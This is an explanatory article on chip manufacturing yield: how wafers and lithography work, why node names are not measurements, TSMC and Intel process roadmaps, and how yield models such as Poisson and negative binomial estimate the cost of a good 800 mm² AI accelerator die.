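# Chip yield, the cost of smaller transistors, and the pace of AI hardware

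## Wafers, process nodes and what yield measures

Yield is the share of the chips on a silicon wafer that work. Chipmakers build many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cut it into separate pieces called dies. Some of those dies always fail. A customer who buys whole wafers pays for the failed dies too, so the price of one working chip depends on the price of the wafer and how many of its dies pass their tests.

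Low yield is a bigger problem for AI hardware than for most chips. The processors that train and run large AI models, called accelerators, contain some of the largest dies made, and large dies fail more often than small ones. Accelerator designers also want the newest manufacturing processes, which print smaller transistors (the electronic switches that do the computing) but have a higher price per wafer and, in the early years, more defects. How fast AI hardware improves depends in part on whether the benefits of smaller transistors still outweigh the higher wafer prices and additional defects.

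### Building a chip in layers

A wafer is a slice of a cylinder of very pure silicon, polished until it is extremely smooth and usually 300 mm across. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that follows. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, such as an insulator or a conductor, and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. A lithography machine then projects a pattern of light onto the resist. With the most common kind of resist, the lit areas become soluble and developing washes them away, leaving openings. Etching with a gas or a chemical bath then removes the film only beneath those openings. Where the layer will form transistors, the factory may also fire ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The factory then strips off the remaining resist and repeats the cycle with the next film.

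The transistors are made first, at the bottom, and the layers above hold the wires that connect them. A chip can have up to 100 layers, and making it can take hundreds of steps and up to four months, according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch company that builds the most advanced lithography machines. Each layer has to line up with the others to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

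High yield is difficult to achieve mostly because that sequence is so long. A die works fully only if every step succeeds at its spot on the wafer, and a factory can rarely repair a layer once others cover it. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the cleanrooms that ASML describes allow at most ten particles between 100 and 200 nm across per cubic metre of air, and none larger.

After the last layer, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into dies. Some wafers hold thousands of dies and others, as Li notes, only a few dozen. Wafers of large AI dies belong to the second group. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², so it could hold at most 88 dies of 800 mm², even with no waste at the round edge.

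### Lithography and the reticle limit

Lithography determines how small a chip's features can be. A lithography machine is essentially a projector. Light picks up a pattern from a plate, called the reticle or mask, and optics shrink it onto the wafer. ASML's *Lithography principles* explains that the machine prints one copy, moves the wafer slightly, and prints the next.

Shorter wavelengths of light allow finer patterns, so chipmakers use deep ultraviolet light for the coarser layers and extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, for the finest. Current EUV machines can resolve features of about 13 nm in a single exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. To make finer features on those machines, a factory must use several exposures or etch steps for one layer, which is called multi-patterning. Each extra pass adds cost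 and another chance of error.

*ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024) gives the industry-standard maximum area for one exposure as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm². This maximum is called the reticle limit. Many small phone chips fit into a single exposure, but each of the largest AI chips needs its own. TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks* reports that processors from Nvidia and Google already reach about 800 mm². The calculations that follow use a die of that size, which fills 93% of the exposure field.

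Designers go so close to the limit because data moves more easily within a die than between dies. Wires within a die are short and very dense, while a signal to another die uses more energy and fewer connections fit along the border. Designers therefore put as much as possible on one die before adding a second. When one die is no longer enough, manufacturers join several in a single package, whose size they also measure in reticles. TSMC (2026), a Taiwanese firm and the world's largest contract chipmaker, said in April that it was producing 5.5-reticle packages and planned a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and twenty stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

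The next generation of lithography machines makes large dies harder to produce. High-NA EUV machines have bigger optics, with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33, and can resolve about 8 nm in one exposure. But the optics shrink the mask's pattern twice as much in one direction, and with masks of the present size that halves the field to 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². An 800 mm² die no longer fits, so a chipmaker would have to stitch it together from two exposures. Stitching slows production and, as TNW points out, creates a seam where yield problems tend to appear. Intel, the American chipmaker that adopted High-NA first, offers its customers either stitching or a layout that fits the smaller field.

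For TSMC's customers, the problem is some years off. In April 2026 the company had no High-NA process on its roadmap through 2029. In September it said in a joint announcement with ASML (2026) that it would use High-NA machines in volume production from 2030, at first with today's 6-inch masks. The two companies want a pilot line by 2031 for 12-inch masks, which would restore the full field, and machines ready for production by 2033. Very large dies could therefore be harder to make in the early 2030s, on whichever layers need High-NA.

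### Why a node name is not a measurement

Each generation of a chip manufacturing process is called a node, and manufacturers sell it under a name. TSMC's recent nodes are N3 and N2, which most people read as 3 nm and 2 nm. After N2 the company switches to angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A16 reads as 1.6 nm and A14 as 1.4 nm. Decades ago the number roughly matched the size of something on the chip. It no longer does, and AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* calls the names "largely arbitrary".

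Pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next, is a real measurement. Engineers usually quote the pitch of the gates (the electrodes that switch transistors on and off) and the pitch of the wires in a dense metal layer. For Intel's 18A process, Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology* lists a gate pitch of 50 nm and a pitch of 32 nm in the lowest metal layer, both far larger than the process's nominal 1.8 nm. A dust particle 100 nm wide, which counts as small in a cleanroom, would span about three wires in that layer.

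Intel's previous process, Intel 3, has the same 50 nm gate pitch as 18A and a slightly tighter metal pitch, 30 nm. The number in the name fell from 3 to 1.8 without a reduction in either pitch.

Yet 18A does pack circuits more tightly. Designers assemble logic from small standard blocks called cells, and in Intel's high-performance library the height of a cell fell from 240 nm to 180 nm. The cell's footprint, measured as its height times the gate pitch, fell by a quarter, from 12,000 nm² to 9,000 nm². Part of the saving came from backside power delivery, which moves the power wiring to the back of the die and leaves the front for the wires that carry signals (Intel, 2026). A process can therefore become denser without shrinking the features that its name seems to refer to.

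Node names also shrink faster than transistor dimensions in official projections. The encyclopedia article *2 nm process* reproduces figures from a 2021 roadmap by the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, in which the node name falls from 7 nm to 1 nm between 2018 and 2027, while the gate pitch falls only from 60 nm to 42 nm. For the 2 nm generation, the roadmap projected a gate pitch of 45 nm and a metal pitch of 20 nm, both tighter than what Intel built. A forecaster who extrapolates from node names will badly overestimate how fast transistors are shrinking.

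The shape of the transistor has also changed. In a fin transistor, current flows through an upright fin of silicon, and the gate wraps over three of its sides. In a nanosheet transistor, current flows through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This gives the gate more control over the current and reduces leakage, so the transistor can be smaller without losing performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. TSMC switched to nanosheets at N2. Its A14 process uses a second generation of them, so it should at least avoid the trouble of introducing a new kind of transistor.

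### The frontier in late 2026

N2 is the most advanced process that TSMC runs in volume. Production began in the fourth quarter of 2025. A new node takes time to bring in much revenue. N2 accounted for 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, when N3 accounted for 33%. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on the October earnings call, gives the third-quarter figures.

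| TSMC process | Volume production | Relation to earlier processes |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | since Q4 2025 | first with nanosheet transistors |
| A16 | 2027 | N2 family, with backside power delivery |
| A14 | 2028 | second-generation nanosheets |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 shrunk to take about 6% less area |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 family, with backside power delivery |

TSMC originally expected A16 in the second half of 2026, but its April 2026 roadmap moved it to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) called this a slip. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told the site that the process would be ready in 2026 and that the timing of volume production depended on customers. Buyers wait just as long either way, but if customers' schedules explain the delay, it is not evidence about defects or yield.

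TSMC has not changed its A14 dates so far. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said risk production, the early runs before a process is ready for volume, was planned for 2027 and volume production for 2028. He repeated both dates in October.

It is less clear which of these processes AI chips will use. Tom's Hardware describes a roadmap with a new node every year for phones and other consumer devices (including A14 and A13) and one every two years for AI and other heavy computing (A16, then A12). However, Wei reported strong interest in A14 from AI customers as well as phone makers, so the division may be less strict than the roadmap suggests. He also said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. If so, any TSMC process that reaches volume production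 by 2030 is already in development. The dates can still change, but a process missing from the list is unlikely to appear by then.

TSMC's rival Intel has its 18A process in volume production for laptop processors and an improved version, 18A-P, in risk production, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *VLSI 2026* (2026). Another rival, Samsung, has begun mass production of its own 2 nm chips, which use transistors with gates that surround the channel, Taiwan News reported.

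### Die yield, package yield and saleable dies

Companies and journalists use "yield" for several different quantities, and a forecaster who mixes them up can be wrong by a large factor.

Die yield is the share of dies on a wafer that pass their tests. "Yield" without a qualifier usually means die yield, which is the measure used to calculate the cost of a die.

Package yield is the share of finished packages that work after assembly. An accelerator package holds one or more logic dies and several stacks of memory, and a bad joint can waste all of them, including parts that passed every earlier test. The risk grows with the number of parts. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package with about thirty dies and memory stacks. If each attachment succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, only about 74% of these packages would work. In October Wei described the yield of N2 as good and that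 of TSMC's 5-reticle packages, which involve a separate process, as very good. He gave no figure for either.

The share of dies that a company can sell may exceed the share that are perfect, because designers often include spare units and sell a partly defective die with the faulty ones switched off. It may also be lower than the share that function, because some working dies run too slowly or use too much power for the product. If a wafer carries 60 large dies, of which 30 are perfect and another 20 have a faulty unit that can be switched off, the company can sell 50 of them. Dividing the wafer price by 30 instead of 50 would overstate the cost of a saleable chip by two thirds.

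Published figures often refer to none of these. In July 2026 TSMC said that A14 had reached "close to 90% 256 megabits SRAM yield". SRAM is fast memory made from the same transistors as the logic, and chipmakers use blocks of it as test pieces because its regular grid makes faults easy to locate. At the density that Tom's Hardware gives for N2, about 38 megabits per square millimetre, a 256-megabit block covers roughly 7 mm², less than a hundredth of the area of an 800 mm² die. The block would presumably be no bigger on A14. TSMC's figure is encouraging for a process two years from volume production, but it cannot be used as the yield of an AI chip.

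### What a finer process has to pay for

The cost of a good die is the price of the wafer divided by the number of working dies on it. Moving to a finer process usually raises this cost at first, because the wafer is more expensive and a new process has more defects than a mature one, which lowers yield. The finer process is worth buying only if its gains in density, speed or energy efficiency make up for the higher wafer price and lower yield.

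In a hypothetical move to a newer process, the wafer price rises by a third and yield on a large die drops from 60% to 50%. A die of the same size then costs 1.6 times as much. If the smaller transistors let it do 1.4 times the work, the silicon for each unit of computation costs about 14% more than on the old process, so the move makes sense only if it saves money elsewhere, mainly on electricity. If yield recovers to 60% a year or two later, the die costs 1.33 times as much as the old one, and the silicon for each unit of computation costs about 5% less than on the old process.

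## Calculating yield and the cost of a good die

The yields of 60% and 50% in that example were assumptions. A forecaster can estimate yield from the area of the die and the defect density, D0, which is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. The calculation also requires an assumption about how defects are spread across the wafer. This assumption hardly matters for a phone chip, but it can change the estimated yield severalfold for a very large die.

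### Defects scattered at random

The simplest assumption is that every defect lands at a random spot, independently of the others. Take a wafer of area W with n defects, and a die of area A. One defect misses the die with probability 1 − A/W. The die works only if all n defects miss it, which happens with probability (1 − A/W)^n. The number of defects is the density times the area, so n = D0·W, and when the wafer is much larger than the die the expression comes very close to

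Y = exp(−A·D0)

This is the Poisson model of yield. Leachman (2014) derives both expressions in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of Berkeley lecture notes, and prefers the exponential because it is easier to handle. The area has to be in square centimetres to match D0, so an 800 mm² die has A = 8.

At a D0 of 0.1 per cm², a 300 mm wafer has about 71 fatal defects. For an 800 mm² die, the exact expression gives a yield of 44.7%, and the exponential gives 44.9%. The average number of defects per die is A·D0, or 0.8. Because defects land at random, 45% of the dies have none, 36% have one, and 19% have two or more.

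A 100 mm² die on the same wafer yields 90.5%. The 800 mm² die covers the area of eight of these, and all eight patches have to be free of defects. The chance of that is 0.905 to the eighth power, or 45%.

Defect densities from different layers add up, so the yields of the layers multiply. Leachman uses this to calculate how much an improvement at a single step would raise the yield of the whole die. The same method gives the loss in yield when a process gets harder. If a new process adds a layer with 0.05 fatal defects per cm², the yield of a 100 mm² die falls by 5% and the yield of an 800 mm² die falls by a third.

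### Why clustering raises yield

By 1964 engineers knew that the Poisson model predicted yields that were far too low for large chips. *Multilevel Clustering Fault Model for IC Manufacture*, by Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Rudnev, traces the discovery to B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs. The paper explains that the predictions were too low because defects tend to cluster, which became clear later. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* lists particles from equipment, processes drifting out of control, and effects at the wafer's edge as typical centres of clusters. Defect density therefore varies between dies, wafers and batches of wafers.

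For a given total number of defects, clustering raises yield, because a second or third defect on a die that has already failed does no further harm. Suppose half of a factory's wafers have 0.025 defects per cm² and the other half have 0.175, so the average is still 0.1. An 800 mm² die then yields 82% on the cleaner wafers and 25% on the others, or 53% overall, compared with 45% if every wafer had the average density. Any variation in density raises yield in this way, so the Poisson yield is the lowest possible for a given average density, as long as defects fall at random within each die.

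Murphy (1964), in *Cost-size optima of monolithic integrated circuits*, allowed for this by averaging the Poisson yield over all the densities that occur:

Y = ∫ exp(−A·D) f(D) dD

Here f(D) describes how common each density D is. Murphy chose a triangle that rises from zero to a peak at D0 and falls back to zero at 2·D0. Adding two independent random numbers, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and D0, produces exactly this triangle. The average of exp(−A·D) over one such number is (1 − exp(−A·D0))/(A·D0), and for the sum of two the averages multiply, which gives Murphy's formula:

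Y = [(1 − exp(−A·D0))/(A·D0)]²

The triangle approximated a bell curve. Stapper (1991), in *On Murphy's yield integral*, showed that the bell curve has an exact solution and wrote of the yield formula's "demise". Murphy's triangular version is still used, though, and Leachman's notes describe it as the usual choice when a factory lacks detailed defect data.

### The negative binomial model and what α means

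In the 1970s Okabe and Stapper replaced the triangle with a gamma distribution, a family of curves whose width depends on a parameter α. The gamma distribution with mean D0 is proportional to D^(α−1)·exp(−α·D/D0). Multiplying it by exp(−A·D), as Murphy's integral requires, gives a curve of the same shape in which α/D0 + A has replaced α/D0 in the exponent. The area under such a curve is proportional to that quantity raised to the power −α. Dividing the new area by the old one leaves

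Y = (1 + A·D0/α)^−α

Engineers call this the negative binomial model because the number of defects per die follows a negative binomial distribution. The standard deviation of the defect density is D0/√α, so a low α means strong clustering. At α = 3, the standard deviation is 58% of the average density.

At α = 1, the variation is as large as the average, and the formula becomes Y = 1/(1 + A·D0), which Leachman calls the Seeds model. As α grows without limit, the variation shrinks toward zero and the formula approaches the Poisson model. Murphy's formula gives results close to those at α = 5.

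Some references use the name "Seeds" for a different formula, exp(−√(A·D0)). TechSpot's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger defends Intel 18A* puts the yield of a 114 mm² die at 50 to 68%, depending on the model, for a D0 of 0.4. The Poisson, Murphy and negative binomial formulas (with α of 1 or more) all give yields between 63% and 69%. The square-root formula gives 51%, so it is probably the source of the low end.

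A factory can calculate α by counting the defects on many dies. If the mean count per die is μ and the variance is σ², then α = μ²/(σ² − μ). If defects are purely random, the variance equals the mean, so α is infinite. With a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.01, α is about 3.

Outsiders have no such counts and must use a published value of α. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of 0.3 to 7. The yield equation in the textbook exercise *Integrated Circuit Cost* is equivalent to setting α = 2, as was the one in the American chip industry's 1997 roadmap. Horton (1998), in *Modeling the yield of mixed-technology die*, suggested 5 as a more cautious value for planning, since a higher α gives a lower predicted yield.

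Horton also described α as a measure of process complexity, and course slides by Baas at UC Davis tie it to the number of mask layers, with α at about 3. This makes some sense even though α is a clustering parameter. Suppose n difficult layers each contribute an equal share of the defects, and the defects on each layer cluster independently of the other layers with α = 1. The layers' yields multiply to (1 + A·D0/n)^−n, which is the negative binomial formula with α = n. Bad patches on different layers fall in different places, so the combined defects are spread more evenly than those on any one layer.

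Modern processes have many difficult layers, which should raise α. Problems that damage many layers at the same place, such as those at the wafer's edge, lower it.

Clustering may also raise yield less on a very large die. The usual negative binomial model assumes that clusters are larger than a die, so that each die has a single defect density. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this assumption may fail for chips of about a square inch, or 645 mm². An 800 mm² die can cover both clean and dirty patches, which moves its yield toward the Poisson figure. Without defect data, α = 3 seems a reasonable central estimate for a large AI die, with Poisson as the pessimistic case. The Seeds formula probably overestimates yield.

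### When the choice of model matters

The models differ by an amount that depends almost entirely on A·D0, the average number of defects per die.

| Die area | D0 (per cm²) | A·D0 | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial (α = 3) | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| 100 mm² | 0.4 | 0.4 | 67% | 68% | 69% | 71% |
| 800 mm² | 0.1 | 0.8 | 45% | 47% | 49% | 56% |
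| 800 mm² | 0.4 | 3.2 | 4% | 9% | 11% | 24% |

Any of the formulas works for the small die. Leachman considers Poisson accurate while A·D0 is below 1. The 800 mm² die is already near that limit at a D0 of 0.1, where a good die costs 24% more under Poisson than under Seeds. At a D0 of 0.4, the Poisson cost is nearly six times the Seeds cost. Bogdanov and colleagues treat clustering as negligible once α exceeds 4 or 5, but that rule also holds only for small dies. With α = 5, the 800 mm² die at a D0 of 0.4 yields 8%, twice the Poisson figure.

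A defect density of 0.4 is realistic for a process not yet in mass production. Intel disclosed that figure for its 18A process in September 2024, several quarters before production. Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields* calculated that an 800 mm² die would yield around 9% at that density and 24.9% at half of it. Both results match Murphy's formula. The Poisson formula would have given lower yields of 4% and 20%.

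The gap is widest when someone measures yield on a small die and extrapolates to a large one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problem Set #6* (2003) has students fit several models to a chip 5 mm square that yields 80%, then apply them to larger chips. For a chip 15 mm square, the Poisson model gives 13% and the negative binomial with α = 1.5 gives 26%. A deliberately extreme model, in which a fifth of the wafer is dead and the rest is perfect, gives 80%. All of them fit the 5 mm chip exactly, so measuring yield at that one size is not enough to tell which is right.

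Examples like this can exaggerate the role of clustering. Bogdanov and colleagues calculate that a chip with 64 million components would have a yield of 0.1% under the Poisson model and 49% with clustering. But their inputs imply α = 0.2, which is outside the range they call typical.

The choice of yield model matters much less when the known yield is for a large die, so a forecaster gains more from one reliable yield for a large AI die than from a better model. For example, if an 800 mm² die yields 60% and a new process doubles the defect density, the yield drops to 36% under Poisson, 39% with α = 3 and 43% under Seeds.

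Recent papers use both kinds of model. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) uses the negative binomial because it accounts for defect clustering. *YAP+* (2025), which covers bonding dies together, uses Poisson for the gaps that particles leave in the bond.

All of these formulas give a yield of 100% for a die of zero area, but Horton reports that observed yields top out at 95 to 97% even for tiny dies, because some failures, such as a badly controlled film thickness, are not random defects. Horton corrects for this by multiplying the result by a constant such as 0.96, which engineers call the systematic yield.

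Leachman describes a way to measure systematic yield and defect density (D0) from a map of good and bad dies on a wafer. An engineer groups neighbouring dies into imaginary dies of two, three or four times the area, counts a group as good only if every die in it works, and plots the logarithm of yield against area. Extending the line back to zero area gives the systematic yield, and the line's slope gives D0.

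Leaving out systematic losses can badly distort the estimate of D0. In a survey that Leachman helped carry out in 2002 and 2003, one factory made a 75 mm² die with an overall yield of 57%. The survey put the systematic yield at 70% and the random yield at 82%, which implies a D0 of 0.27. Attributing every failure to random defects would have given 0.75. The process was old, with 250 nm features, but the same calculation applies today.

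### Dies per wafer

The next quantity is the number of whole dies on a wafer. The upper limit of 88 dies of 800 mm² ignores the round edge, where many positions hold only part of a die. A common estimate subtracts them:

N = π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and A is the die's area in square millimetres. The last term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which is roughly the number of die positions lost at the wafer's edge. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use this formula and round down. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, it gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies.

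Larger dies waste a larger share of the wafer at its edge. The edge eliminates 27% of the positions that area alone would allow for the 800 mm² die, but only 9% for a 100 mm² die, so 640 of the smaller dies fit on the wafer.

The formula leaves out the die's shape, the narrow lanes where the saw cuts, and the wafer's unused outer ring. De Vries (2005) compared several such formulas with exact counts in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* and found that the average of a die's width and height is the right way to account for its shape. *CATCH*, an open-source cost calculator by Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025), instead places rectangles on a circle one row or column at a time and keeps the arrangement that fits the most.

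Tom's Hardware found that a wafer has room for 59 to 65 dies of about 800 mm², depending on the settings. This range is only a rough guide because the example die was 34.8 mm long, which is too long for the 33 mm side of an exposure field. An error of a few dies changes the estimated cost of a good die by less than 10%, but uncertainty about yield can change it by half.

### The cost of a good die

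With N dies on a wafer, a yield Y and a wafer price P, the average cost is

cost per good die = P/(N·Y)

For the running example, the wafer price and yield come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimated the production cost of Nvidia's B200. This accelerator has two dies of about 800 mm² each, made on TSMC's 4NP process. Epoch AI estimates the wafer price at $17,000 and the die yield at somewhere between 40% and 70%, with 60% most likely. At 60% the wafer carries 38.4 good dies on average, and each costs

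$17,000/(64 × 0.60) = $443

If the yield were 70% instead, a good die would cost $379, and at 40% it would cost $664. The range is lopsided because yield is in the denominator, so a ten-point change in yield changes the cost more when yield is low. None of these figures includes packaging or memory.

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the two logic dies at about $900 together, close to twice the $443 calculated for one die. Both calculations start from the same wafer price and range of yields, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not those inputs.

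A larger die costs more because fewer fit on the wafer and a smaller share of them work. With the same $17,000 wafer, a D0 of 0.1 and the Poisson model, a 100 mm² die costs about $29, while an 800 mm² die costs about $591, which is about twenty times as much for eight times the area.

The cost of a good die rises more steeply with area when the die has more defects on average. Lecture slides by DeHon (2022) at the University of Pennsylvania describe the cost as close to linear in area while a die averages fewer than about 0.5 defects, and exponential well beyond that point. Baas's slides describe cost as growing with the fourth power of area. The negative binomial formula with α = 3 approaches this result when defects are very common, because yield is then inversely proportional to the cube of area and the number of dies per wafer is inversely proportional to area.

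The base case, with about half a defect per die, is still far from that limit. Shrinking the die by 10%, to 720 mm², would cut its cost by about 17%, or half the 34% that a fourth-power rule would give. That saving is still worthwhile for a designer who has some freedom over die size.

### Working back from yield to defect density

Journalists and analysts often report a yield but no defect density. To apply that yield to a different die, a forecaster first has to solve for the defect density, D0. Under the Poisson model, D0 = −ln(Y)/A, and under the negative binomial model, D0 = (α/A)·(Y^(−1/α) − 1).

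A yield of 60% at 800 mm² implies a D0 of 0.064 per cm² under Poisson, 0.067 under Murphy, 0.070 with α = 3 and 0.083 under Seeds. These differences don't matter as long as the same model is used to derive D0 from yield and to calculate yield from D0. Putting the Seeds value of 0.083 into the Poisson formula would give a yield of 51% instead of 60%.

Published cost models often use very different defect densities. Graening and colleagues, whose test case is also an 800 mm² die, assume 0.5 defects per cm² for every process from 40 nm to 3 nm, which they call good for a mature process. They count only 70% of a 3 nm die as critical area, where a defect would be fatal, so the density of fatal defects is 0.35 per cm². At that density, the base-case die would yield 14% with α = 3 and cost about $1,900. Du and colleagues assume a much lower density of 0.03 to 0.05 per cm² for a 28 nm process.

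A defect density of 0.5 looks too high for a mature process today. TSMC's N7 and N5 processes had already reached about 0.33 by three quarters before mass production, according to Tom's Hardware. Such papers are a reasonable source for the equations, but manufacturers' own figures, where they exist, are a better source for the defect density.

### Common errors with yield figures

In December 2024, amid press reports of poor yields on 18A, Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger objected that a yield percentage means nothing without a die size (PC Gamer, *Pat Gelsinger rallies against claims some chipmakers are struggling*). Gelsinger had an obvious interest in defending 18A, but he was right. Under the Poisson model, a 10% yield implies a D0 of 0.29 if the die is 800 mm², which would be respectable for a process still in development, but a disastrous 2.3 if the die is 100 mm².

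A related mistake is to assume that an AI chip has the same yield as a phone chip. Phone chips are often the first products on a new process, so early reports of good yield usually refer to dies of around 100 mm². If such a die yields 90%, an 800 mm² die on the same process yields 43% under Poisson, 47% with α = 3 and 53% under Seeds. On a $17,000 wafer, assuming 90% for the large die gives a cost of $295 per good die, when the true figure is between $500 and $620.

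Published yield figures can also contain simple mistakes. Tom's Hardware reported that a wafer with 625 positions and a yield of 68.2% produced 587 perfect phone chips, but 68.2% of 625 is 426. Multiplying the number of dies on a wafer by the yield is a quick way to check any published count of good dies.

A subtler error is to leave salvaged dies, which are sold with a faulty unit switched off, out of the cost formula. The formulas for Y exclude these dies, so they have to be added when calculating cost. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia and Broadcom build a great deal of redundancy into their large dies, so their usable yield is well above what a yield calculator gives.

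Some of Epoch AI's 60% may therefore be salvaged dies. If a third of the usable dies were salvaged, only 40% of all dies would be perfect, and the Poisson D0 would be 0.115 instead of 0.064. The $443 would not change, since salvaged dies are still usable. But a forecast that applied a D0 of 0.064 to a chip of the same size without spare parts would give a yield of 60% when the real yield was 40%.

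## Why smaller features cause more defective dies

The defect density in the yield formulas, D0, includes only defects that kill a die. Many particles and printing errors are harmless because they are too small or are in places where there is nothing to damage. Smaller defects can kill a circuit with finer features, so D0 rises even if the factory is no dirtier than before. A finer process also tends to need more steps, each of which can introduce defects, and at the smallest sizes some features randomly fail to print.

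### Critical area

A speck of stray metal between two wires causes a short circuit only if it touches both. The critical area is the part of a die where the centre of a defect must land to cause a failure, and it grows with the size of the defect.

In a layer of parallel wires of width s, separated by gaps of the same width, a round speck of diameter x can bridge a gap only if x is larger than s. It then causes a short circuit if its centre lands in a strip of width x − s centred on the gap. These strips repeat every 2s, so the critical area is a fraction (x − s)/(2s) of the layer. At x = 3s the strips meet, and a speck of that size or larger causes a short wherever it lands.

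The next ingredient is how common each size is. The usual assumption is that small defects greatly outnumber large ones, with the number per unit area proportional to 1/x³. If k is the constant of proportionality, the number of fatal defects per unit area is

F = ∫ₛ³ˢ [(x − s)/(2s)]·(k/x³) dx + ∫₃ₛ^∞ (k/x³) dx = k/(9s²) + k/(18s²) = k/(6s²)

The same result holds for spots of missing metal that break a wire, with the roles of wires and gaps swapped. Fatal defects per unit area therefore rise as the inverse square of the feature size. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 times its old value, F rises by a factor of 1/0.49, or about 2.

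The higher density of fatal defects affects an existing design and a new large die very differently. An 800 mm² design shrunk to 0.7 times its size in each direction covers 392 mm². It has half the area and twice the density of fatal defects, so its yield stays at 60%. About 146 dies fit on a wafer instead of 64, so at the same $17,000 wafer price each good die costs $194 instead of $443.

AI chip designers usually fill the freed area with more circuits. A new 800 mm² die on the finer process has twice the transistors and twice as many fatal defects on average, so its yield falls from 60% to 39% (with α = 3) and a good die costs about $680. Each transistor still costs 23% less than on the old die, compared with 56% less on the small shrunken die. Most of that difference comes from keeping the die at the reticle limit.

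These figures assume that the new process starts out as dirty as the old one. In practice, manufacturers keep removing sources of particles. By the same calculation, they have to halve the number of defects of every size to keep the yield of a reticle-sized die constant through a 0.7× shrink.

The s in the formula has to be a physical dimension, such as gate pitch, rather than a node name. The node names on the IEEE roadmap for 2018 to 2027 would imply 49 times as many fatal defects, while the projected gate pitch implies only twice as many. Intel's 18A has pitches no tighter than those of Intel 3, so by this measure its smaller cells should have reduced yield little or not at all.

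The cube law is an approximation. NPTEL's *Module 11*, an Indian university lecture, writes the distribution of defect sizes as 1/x^p and gives p as about 3 for a factory with a good cleanroom. A lower p means an unusual number of large defects. F rises as 1/s^(p−1), so at p = 4 a 0.7× shrink multiplies fatal defects by 2.9 instead of 2. That shrink lowers the yield of even an unchanged design from 60% to about 49%.

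Measured defect sizes don't follow the cube law exactly either. Stamenkovic and Stojadinovic (1992), in *New defect size distribution function*, found that a gamma function fits them much better. The cube law must also fail for very small defects, since it predicts infinitely many of them, while real distributions rise to a peak and then fall. Ferris-Prabhu (1988), in *Yield implications and scaling laws for submicrometer devices*, derived separate scaling laws for features smaller than the peak defect size. At that scale, most defects are already large enough to kill a die, so further shrinking adds fewer new fatal defects. For particles, it is reasonable to assume by default that the number of fatal defects doubles with each 0.7× shrink, but this is only an approximation.

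### Many layers

The defect densities of all the layers add up, so each layer can have very few fatal defects. The base-case die's D0 is 0.064 per cm² (the Poisson value for a 60% yield). If a hundred layers contributed equally to it, each could have only 0.00064 fatal defects per cm², or about one on every second wafer.

A finer process usually needs more layers or more exposures per layer. If a process went from 80 layers to 100 and the defects per layer stayed the same, its D0 would rise by a quarter and the yield of the base-case die would drop from 60% to 53%.

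Vias are the vertical plugs that connect one layer of wires to the next. A via either conducts or it doesn't, so engineers usually assign each via a failure rate instead of using a range of defect sizes. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, a chip has a memory block and a logic block, the factory's metal layer has 1 defect per cm², and one via in ten million fails.

| Block | Critical area for metal | Vias | Metal yield | Via yield | Block yield |
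|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3 mm² | 2 million | 97.0% | 81.9% | 79.5% |
| Logic | 5 mm² | 100,000 | 95.1% | 99.0% | 94.2% |

The chip's yield is the product of the two block yields, about 75%. Most of the loss comes from vias in the memory block, although that block has the smaller critical area for metal defects. A single D0 for the whole chip doesn't show this, and using it can give a misleading yield estimate for the next chip if the mix of memory and logic is different.

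The exercise's remedy is a wider metal border around each via, which makes the via less likely to fail. Every extra 0.1 µm cuts the failure rate tenfold but raises the critical area for metal by 10%. A border of 0.2 µm would lift the memory block's yield from 79% to 96%. In the exercise's last question, the die also grows by 10% per step, so this border makes it 20% larger and the number of good chips per wafer rises by only about 1%. Looser design rules often raise yield, but they lose some of the density that the finer process was supposed to provide.

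### Random failures in EUV lithography

Stochastic defects are missing, broken or merged features that arise because light, electrons and resist molecules all behave randomly at very small scales. A factory can trace particles to a leaking valve or a worn part and fix it, but stochastic defects have no such source.

EUV lithography is especially prone to random defects because it uses few photons. An EUV photon has an energy of 92 electronvolts, 14 times that of a photon from the deep ultraviolet machines that print coarser layers, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024). The same amount of light energy therefore contains one-fourteenth as many photons.

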